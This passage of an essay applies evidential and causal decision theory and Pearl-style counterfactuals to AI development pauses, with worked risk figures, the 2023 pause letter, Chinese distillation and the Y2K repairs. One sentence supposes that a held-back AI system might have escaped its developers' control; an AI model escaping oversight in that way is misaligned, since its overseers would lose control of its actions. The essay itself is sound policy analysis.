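John's captors toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will free him, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that indicates the result with 90% reliability, red for tails and green for heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. After the first round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

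Paying can't change how the coin landed. But if John is someone who pays, he may already have rigged the light, so a red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version designed to avoid disputes about how memory loss affects probabilities, his chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, so EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture.

The tickle defence doesn't help, because the strength of the evidence depends on what John actually chooses, not on how he felt beforehand. The argument about getting rich now counts against EDT too, since the captors torture people who pay just as often as people who don't. Ahmed would rather reserve the ostrich charge for theories that recommend changing beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that, but paying $1 to make a warning less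 informative seems almost as bad.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT's advice might change if people could choose only options they would still endorse after choosing them. Their case also involves memory erasure, which legislators don't undergo between votes. For decisions about a pause, the case is mainly a reason to trust CDT in the rare situations where the tickle defence fails.

### Who needs which figure?

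People who aren't deciding whether to pause should use the evidential figure. An insurer that covers large AI accidents can't usually affect government policy. If it hears only that a pause has begun, it should raise its estimate of the risk, just as the estimate in the alarm example rises from 18.2% to 25.9%. A citizen deciding whether to store food should do the same.

The same news of a pause should make a citizen less worried if she has already seen the alarm. In alarmed worlds, the risk is 38% before anyone knows whether there will be a pause and 30% once one begins.

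A legislator needs P(doom | what is known, do(policy)). She should use all her evidence, including what she can infer from other people's behaviour, but give it the same weight for each option. Suppose a pause is about to happen and only she can block it. The coming pause is evidence that the danger is high, but blocking it wouldn't reduce that danger.

| Who is asking | Figure needed | In the alarm example |
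|---|---|---|
| An insurer or citizen who hears only that a pause has begun | P(doom \| pause) | 25.9% |
| An insurer or citizen who also knows of an alarm | P(doom \| alarm, pause) | 30% |
| A legislator who doesn't know whether there has been an alarm | P(doom \| do(policy)) | 12.5% with a pause, 22% without |
| A legislator who has seen an alarm | P(doom \| alarm, do(policy)) | 30% with a pause, 50% without |
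| A legislator who can block a pause that is about to happen | P(doom \| heading for a pause, do(policy)) | 25.9% with the pause, 43.5% without |
| An advocate who can make a pause more likely | The effect of a pause in the worlds where she changes the outcome | 20 points in alarmed worlds, 5 points in calm ones |

### What can an advocate achieve?

Most people who argue for a pause can't impose one, but they may be able to make one more likely. The benefit of their advocacy depends on how likely each kind of world is, how much they raise the chance of a pause in it, and how much a pause would help there.

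Suppose one campaign drafts a bill that legislators can pass quickly in an emergency. It raises the chance of a pause after an alarm by 10 points, from 60% to 70%. The total risk of catastrophe falls by 0.6 percentage points:

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006

Another campaign tries to persuade legislators who have seen no alarm, and raises the chance of a pause in calm worlds from 5% to 15%. The total risk falls by 0.35 points:

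0.70 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0035

The first campaign raises the overall chance of a pause by only 3 points, compared with 7 for the second. It still does more good, because a pause in an alarmed world prevents four times as much risk.

An advocate who used the evidential figures would think both campaigns were harmful, because the risk is 9.8 points higher given a pause than given none. If she multiplied that gap by the amount each campaign adds to the chance of a pause, she would conclude that the first campaign raises the risk by about 0.3 points and the second by about 0.7.

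Even the interventional figures for all worlds would mislead her. Imposing a pause in every world lowers the risk by 9.5 points. Using that number, she would estimate a benefit of about 0.29 points for the first campaign, less than half the true figure, and 0.67 points for the second, nearly twice the true figure. She needs the effect in the worlds where her campaign changes whether a pause happens. Those worlds may be unusual in other ways too. For example, a government that pauses only because of a campaign may enforce the pause less strictly than one already determined to act.

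These calculations assume that campaigns affect the risk only through pauses. A campaign might also persuade companies to spend more on safety, or provoke a backlash that makes later regulation harder, and an advocate should count those effects separately.

### Others who reason alike

A decision to pause might also be evidence about what others will decide. In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, pausing may look much better to a company if its own decision to do so is evidence that its rivals will pause too.

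Some of this connection would be causal. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic called, in an essay on 4 June, for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In the same essay, quoted by Lawfare, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Another company could therefore make Anthropic more likely to pause by pausing first, which both EDT and CDT count as a benefit. Companies might also pause at the same time because they had all seen the same alarm. This is ordinary confounding, and a company that already knows about the alarm can adjust for it.

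The theories conflict when the only link between two deciders is that they reason alike. Suppose the United States and China decide on the same day whether to pause, and neither can see what the other does. As in the earlier example, the risk is 22% if neither pauses, 24% if only one does and 8% if both do. American officials think there is a 10% chance that China will pause. But because the two governments think similarly, that chance is 40% given that the United States pauses and 5% given that it doesn't.

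| | If the United States pauses | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 24% = 22.4% | 0.10 × 24% + 0.90 × 22% = 22.2% |
| EDT | 0.40 × 8% + 0.60 × 24% = 17.6% | 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 22% = 22.1% |

CDT slightly favours carrying on, because an American pause wouldn't influence China. EDT strongly favours a pause. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as if they were deciding what everyone with the same decision procedure will do, so it also strongly favours a pause if the two governments really use the same procedure. But it doesn't support the argument that pauses are bad news, because no decision procedure determines whether there has been an alarm.

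This only partly supports the evidential reading. The American officials still shouldn't use the 25.9% that a bystander would infer from a pause, since they know whether there has been an alarm. They would add only the evidence that their decision gives them about China. Here that evidence makes pausing look better, but it could also make pausing look worse. If Chinese leaders were good at predicting American pauses and saw them as chances to get ahead, a decision to pause would be a sign that China was about to speed up.

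It is hard to judge how alike competitors are. AI companies face similar pressures, but a company in the lead has different reasons to pause from one that is behind, and the two may have seen different evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two companies that each have a private warning system and may suspect each other of exaggerating the danger. In the model, the companies can set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place. A company that pauses because of its own test results therefore can't assume that a similar rival with different results will do the same.

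In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that these correlations should matter even to people who think CDT is probably right. In one of their examples, taking both boxes guarantees one extra dose of a life-saving cure, while taking one box is strong evidence that it contains ten. If many similar people elsewhere in a vast universe face the same choice, taking one box is also evidence that they will each get ten doses. The stakes grow with the number of such people under EDT, but not under CDT. Someone who is unsure which theory is right and cares about everyone equally should therefore usually follow EDT.

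The argument assumes that people should hedge between decision theories, and that they can compare the stakes under one theory with those under another. Many legislators would also reject the idea that they should vote for the benefit of distant civilisations. But even if a legislator accepted the whole argument, it wouldn't give her a reason to avoid a pause on the grounds that pauses are bad news. If she has seen an alarm, her vote for a pause is evidence that similar legislators who have seen alarms will do the same. To judge whether that is good news, she has to know what a pause would achieve in each of their worlds.

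## How should a past pause, or the lack of one, be judged?

Suppose a pause begins in 2027, and by the end of 2050 AI has caused no catastrophe. People will argue about whether the pause saved them, and they won't be able to settle it with either of the probabilities that mattered in 2027. In the alarm example, P(doom | no pause) is 16.1%, but it describes worlds that never paused, most of which were calm. P(doom | do(no pause)), which is 22%, averages over every kind of world. By 2050 people also know that their own world paused and survived.

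If a world paused and survived, the pause suggests that there had been an alarm, so carrying on would have been riskier than in an average world. The survival is some evidence that the world was fairly safe to begin with. On the counterfactual reading, we use both facts to estimate what would have happened under the other policy.

### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method for answering such questions, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) describe it in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, has three steps:

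1. Update on what happened. Use the known facts to revise one's beliefs about the background conditions, meaning everything that influenced events from outside the model.
2. Change the policy. Set it to the other value, as with do( ), and leave the revised background conditions alone.
3. Predict what would have followed.

In the alarm example, 860 of the 4,000 futures have a pause, and 637 of those have no catastrophe. There was an alarm in 504 of the 637, so the first step gives a 79% chance of an alarm. Given the pause alone, the chance would be 84%, so the absence of a catastrophe is slight evidence against an alarm. The second step removes the pause but leaves any alarm in place.

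The third step is harder because the example doesn't specify which half of the alarmed worlds would end in catastrophe if nobody paused. The worlds that survived with a pause may mostly be ones that would have survived without it.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for questions like this. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened. If the cause is a pause and the outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, these become:

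- Necessity: there was a pause and no catastrophe. How likely is it that a catastrophe would have happened without the pause?
- Sufficiency: there was no pause, and a catastrophe happened. How likely is it that a pause would have prevented it?

### Did the pause avert a catastrophe?

The first of these can be worked out by counting. If someone prevented a pause in all 4,000 futures, 22% of them, or 880, would end in catastrophe. Of those catastrophes, 506 are in futures that had no pause anyway. The other 374 must be in the 860 futures that did pause. (This relies on the alarm being the only confounder, as the 22% does.)

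With the pause, 223 of the 860 futures ended in catastrophe. Assume for now that a pause never causes a catastrophe. Those 223 would then have ended in catastrophe without a pause too, which accounts for 223 of the 374. The remaining 151 must be among the 637 futures that paused and survived, so the chance that the pause averted a catastrophe is 151/637, or 23.7%. Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same answer:

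[P(no doom) − P(no doom | do(no pause))] / P(pause and no doom)

= (0.81775 − 0.78) / 0.15925

= 0.03775 / 0.15925 = 0.237

Now drop the assumption. Some of the 223 catastrophes might have happened only because of the pause, perhaps because careless developers took the lead. Those futures would have been safe without a pause, so more of the 374 must be among the survivors. In the extreme case, the pause caused all 223, and all 374 are among the survivors:

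[P(doom | do(no pause)) − P(no pause and doom)] / P(pause and no doom)

= (0.22 − 0.1265) / 0.15925

= 0.0935 / 0.15925 = 0.587

The chance that the pause averted a catastrophe is therefore between 23.7% and 58.7%. Oddly, the more often pauses cause catastrophes, the more likely it is that a pause followed by no catastrophe averted one. This is because the average effect of pausing is fixed, so harm in some worlds must be balanced by extra benefit in others.

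Someone who also knows there was an alarm gets a higher and wider range, from 28.6% to 71.4%. A court could not decide whether the pause had "more probably than not" averted a catastrophe, because both ranges include 50%.

The same method applies to the 506 futures in which a catastrophe follows a failure to pause. If a pause never causes a catastrophe, pausing would have prevented 229 of these catastrophes, or 45.3%. Without that assumption, pausing could have prevented between 45.3% and all of them.

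When pauses do no harm, these results also add up to the interventional result. A pause averted a catastrophe in 151 of the 4,000 futures and would have averted one in another 229. Together these make 380 futures, or 9.5% of the total, so imposing a pause lowers the risk by 9.5 percentage points.

### Why better experiments would not help

The range is wide even though the example includes everything that a perfect experiment could show. Imagine assigning pauses by coin toss to thousands of alarmed worlds. The experimenters would find a 50% risk without a pause and a 30% risk with one. But each world either pauses or doesn't, so nobody would ever see what the same world does under both policies. The table shows three ways in which 100 alarmed worlds could produce those results:

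| | Pauses never cause a catastrophe | The two outcomes are unrelated | Pauses cause as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with or without a pause | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Catastrophe only without a pause | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Catastrophe only with a pause | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| No catastrophe either way | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Chance that the pause averted one, if none followed | 28.6% | 50% | 71.4% |

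Every column has 50 catastrophes without a pause and 30 with one, so no experiment could distinguish the columns. The middle column might be right if luck decides the outcome independently under each policy. It gives a 41.6% chance that the pause averted a catastrophe, across alarmed and calm worlds combined. The last column is hard to believe because it implies that pausing caused every catastrophe that happened during a pause. The true chance is probably nearer the low end of the range, although it could be higher if a pause lets careless developers catch up.

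Claims about what would have happened otherwise can sometimes be tested with data, though some statisticians consider them unscientific because nobody can observe both outcomes. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 without it, so the drug looks nearly harmless. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users died and 28 of the 1,000 non-users did. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the manufacturer is responsible.

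Tian and Pearl chose those numbers to make the point, and real data will rarely be so convenient. Otherwise, the range narrows only with added knowledge of how the cause works, which is the approach of *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). After a pause, engineers could study the systems that companies had held back. If they found that one of those systems would have escaped its developers' control, that would be much stronger evidence for crediting the pause than any of these percentages.

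### "Had there been no pause, there would have been no alarm"

Pearl's second step leaves the past as it was. But people can also imagine a different present as the result of a different past. Someone who says "had there been no pause, there would have been no alarm" is using a backtracking counterfactual, reasoning from the policy back to its causes.

David Lewis argued in 1979 that we don't normally reason this way. To evaluate "had there been no pause", we keep history as it was until shortly before the decision, then imagine a "small miracle" that makes the decision go differently. Lewis discussed a case in which two friends, Jim and Jack, quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Each argument sounds reasonable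 alone, but their conclusions contradict each other.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues put backtracking into Pearl's framework. They keep every causal law and change the background conditions, preferring small changes to large ones, rather than breaking a law to change the policy. In their example, X is set by chance, Y is X plus a chance amount, and Z is X plus Y plus another chance amount. Someone observes that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, so the last chance amount must be −1. To find what Z would have been if Y had been 3, Pearl's method sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, which gives 3. Under backtracking, a change in the background conditions must account for the higher Y, and the answer depends on which change seems most likely. If only X had changed, to 2, Z would have been 4. If X and the chance amount in Y had each been 0.5 higher, Z would have been 3.5.

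The freest form of backtracking is to ignore what actually happened and imagine a typical world without a pause. In the alarm example, that gives a risk of 16.1%, the evidential figure. So a person who judges a past pause this way makes the same mistake as a legislator who uses P(doom | no pause) to plan a future one.

This mistake is easy to miss in a debate. A critic might say, "If we hadn't paused, it would have been because nothing frightening had happened, and then we would have been fine. So the pause achieved nothing." The first sentence may be true, but it describes a world where nothing frightening happened, so it doesn't show that the pause achieved nothing in a world where something did. A supporter can make the opposite mistake by saying, "A government that didn't pause would have ignored every other warning too." This argument credits the pause with the effects of everything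 else a competent government does.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most didn't when asked about its effects. Exact wording also matters, because people use it to guess how the event came about. "What would have happened if the bill had failed by one vote, after the same accident?" specifies why there was no pause, which "What would have happened without the pause?" leaves open.

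Backtracking is useful for some purposes, such as diagnosis. Some philosophers think that historians also reason this way, considering only changes that were likely at the time. That rule works well for choosing which alternatives to discuss, but not for deciding what a pause achieved. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking can't always distinguish a cause from a mere sign. If pauses and safety always occurred together because a third factor caused both, "had there been no pause, we would have been less safe" would still be true on a backtracking reading.

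### The pause that did not happen in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute a year later, thought they had, if anything, sped up.

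There was no pause in 2023, and no catastrophe has followed. If pausing can't cause a catastrophe, the world would also have avoided one with a pause, so a pause would have prevented no catastrophe so far. The conclusion that a pause was unnecessary is therefore nearly right for the years up to now.

But this is weak evidence about how dangerous it was to carry on. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that carrying on was safe and that it posed a 2% risk of catastrophe by now. The years without a catastrophe should reduce her confidence in the second view only from 50% to 49.5%. If the second view had put the risk at 50%, her confidence in it should fall to 33%. The record counts against people who expected an early disaster, but hardly at all against those who feared a small risk or a later disaster.

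Much of the case for pausing was about later systems. The institute wanted companies to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. Nobody can yet say whether starting that work earlier would have made the systems of 2026 and beyond safer, because it isn't known how those systems will turn out.

To judge the decision not to pause, one has to keep March 2023 as it was and change only that decision. GPT-4 was two weeks old, and OpenAI said it was not yet training GPT-5, so six months without large training runs might have delayed its next model by less than six months. Rivals might also have used the time. Fortune (2023) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's objection that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". This is a claim about what would have followed a pause, so it belongs in the third step. It would be backtracking to imagine that the companies stopped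 because they were much more frightened, or much more willing to cooperate, than they were.

The refusal showed that a public request was not enough to stop competing companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the situation a collective action problem. The refusal showed much less about whether the companies would have obeyed a law. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly, but no government did.

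The letter's effect is a separate question from the pause's effect. According to The Decoder, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, considers the letter a success because it brought the dangers of AI into mainstream discussion. Aguirre lists regulation that followed within a year, including an American executive order, a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union's AI Act. But the release of GPT-4 could have led people both to sign the letter and to demand regulation, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Much of this would probably have happened without the letter.

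### Why did Chinese models catch up?

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about its cause, as a dispute from November 2026 shows. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Chinese developers use distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. An American official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

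Both could be right. Suppose Chinese models were once 12 months behind and are now six, but would be 10 months behind without distillation and 11 without the other advances. Distillation was then necessary for four of the six months gained, and the other advances for five. These add up to more than six because the causes worked together, with good engineering making the distilled answers more useful. An official who says most of the gain depended on distillation would be correct, and so would a developer who says the same about engineering.

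"Without distillation" is ambiguous too. Reuters reports a former Alibaba engineer's explanation that distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power, because they can use an American model's answer to one expensive question many times. On a backtracking reading, then, if Chinese developers hadn't distilled, that might have been because they had plenty of chips, in which case they might have caught up anyway. To measure what distillation contributed, one should keep the chip shortage and imagine that American companies had successfully blocked the practice. Chinese developers would then have put more effort into other methods, and any gains from those should count because they would have been an effect of the block.

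The documents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation happened, but not how much weaker Chinese models would be without it. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A company could train the same model with and without such examples, which would measure their effect on that model but not on a whole industry.

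If the American official is right, Chinese developers depend on stronger American models to learn from, so an American pause would slow them too. They could still catch up with the last model released before the pause, but would find it harder to overtake it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. People who blame distillation for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear that a pause would give China the lead.

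### The year 2000 bug

Successful prevention is hard to recognize because the disaster it prevented never happens. The best-known case in computing is the year 2000 bug. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs in the United States and perhaps $500 billion worldwide. When the date changed, only minor problems occurred.

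*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) argues that world trade would have been seriously disrupted without the Y2K repairs. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) argues that most of the money spent on them was wasted, because places that had done little or nothing also had hardly any trouble. This comparison looks like a natural experiment, with Italy and Eastern Europe as the untreated group.

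But repairs in one country also protected others. Italy's coordinator for the problem took office in late 1998 and had no staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with important utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed," because multinational companies had been working with them without telling the government. Countries that started late could also copy solutions that others had published, and many had fewer computers to repair. In Russia and Ukraine, foreign organisations helped engineers to repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power plants by hand. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody anywhere had made repairs. The Conversation asserts that the efforts of those who prepared protected those who didn't, but this can't explain every office that had no trouble, since a bank's repairs didn't protect a small business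 with an unrepaired payroll program.

In *Y2K*, Quiggin looks back after 25 years and finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the threat was real, meaning that a disaster was certain without repairs. If she trusted the repairs completely, she learned nothing from a quiet New Year, because she expected one either way. She would still think it 50% likely that the repairs had averted a disaster. If she had given the repairs an 80% chance of working, that figure would fall to 44%, and if she had given them only 20%, it would fall to 17%.

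By this reasoning, the smooth outcome should have persuaded some experts that the threat was smaller than they had feared. Umpleby reports that people who had followed the problem closely were surprised by how smoothly it went, so they must have doubted the repairs. The threat from microchips built into equipment was clearly smaller than feared. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) records that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts had projected a failure rate of 2–3%, but tests late in 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

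Slate found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had since investigated whether the money was well spent. Programmers could have taken unrepaired copies of old programs, set the clock forward and seen what failed. That would have come close to observing the same program both with and without repairs. It would not have shown how failures spread through an economy, but programmers would have learned far more than anyone could after a worldwide pause in AI development.

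### Was it wise, and did it matter?

A decision is wise or unwise given what the decision-maker knew, or could easily have found out, at the time, even if she never learns whether it made the difference. For example, a legislator might pause AI development after an alarm and lower the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 30%. If the pause's downsides are as bad as 10 percentage points of added risk, she has decided well. But if pauses never cause catastrophes and no catastrophe follows, there is a 71% chance that the world would have been fine without the pause. Most wise pauses would turn out to have been unnecessary in this sense, just as most people who wear a seat belt never crash.

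A legislator who refuses to pause after the same alarm has a 50% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If none occurs, she may claim that the outcome proves she was right to refuse, when she was only lucky.

People arguing about the year 2000 bug often confuse these standards. The Senate committee defended the spending by citing the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999. That is the right kind of evidence for judging whether the decision was wise, but it doesn't show that the repairs averted a disaster. Quiggin observed that little went wrong in unprepared countries. This is evidence about whether the repairs were needed, but nobody could have known it in advance, so it doesn't show that the decision was unwise.

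Quiggin also has a better argument that the later spending was unwise. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, since many programs deal with future dates. If so, about twice as many failures should have occurred in 2000 as in 1999. But nobody reported a failure in a critical system during 1999, even though some organisations were poorly prepared. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited and fixed problems as they appeared.

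This argument uses only evidence that people had before the deadline, so it is a fair criticism of their decisions. But by 1999 companies had repaired many of the most important systems, so the calm was partly a result of earlier spending and can't show that this spending was a mistake. Waiting for failures is also more sensible for a payroll program than for a nuclear reactor, and Quiggin makes an exception for systems that depend critically on exact timing.

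To justify their decision, the companies that declined to pause in 2023 would have to argue that, given what they knew that March, the likely reduction in risk was not worth six months' delay. They can't justify it by pointing to the years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe in 2030 also wouldn't prove them wrong, unless they had good reason in 2023 to think that a pause would make one less likely.
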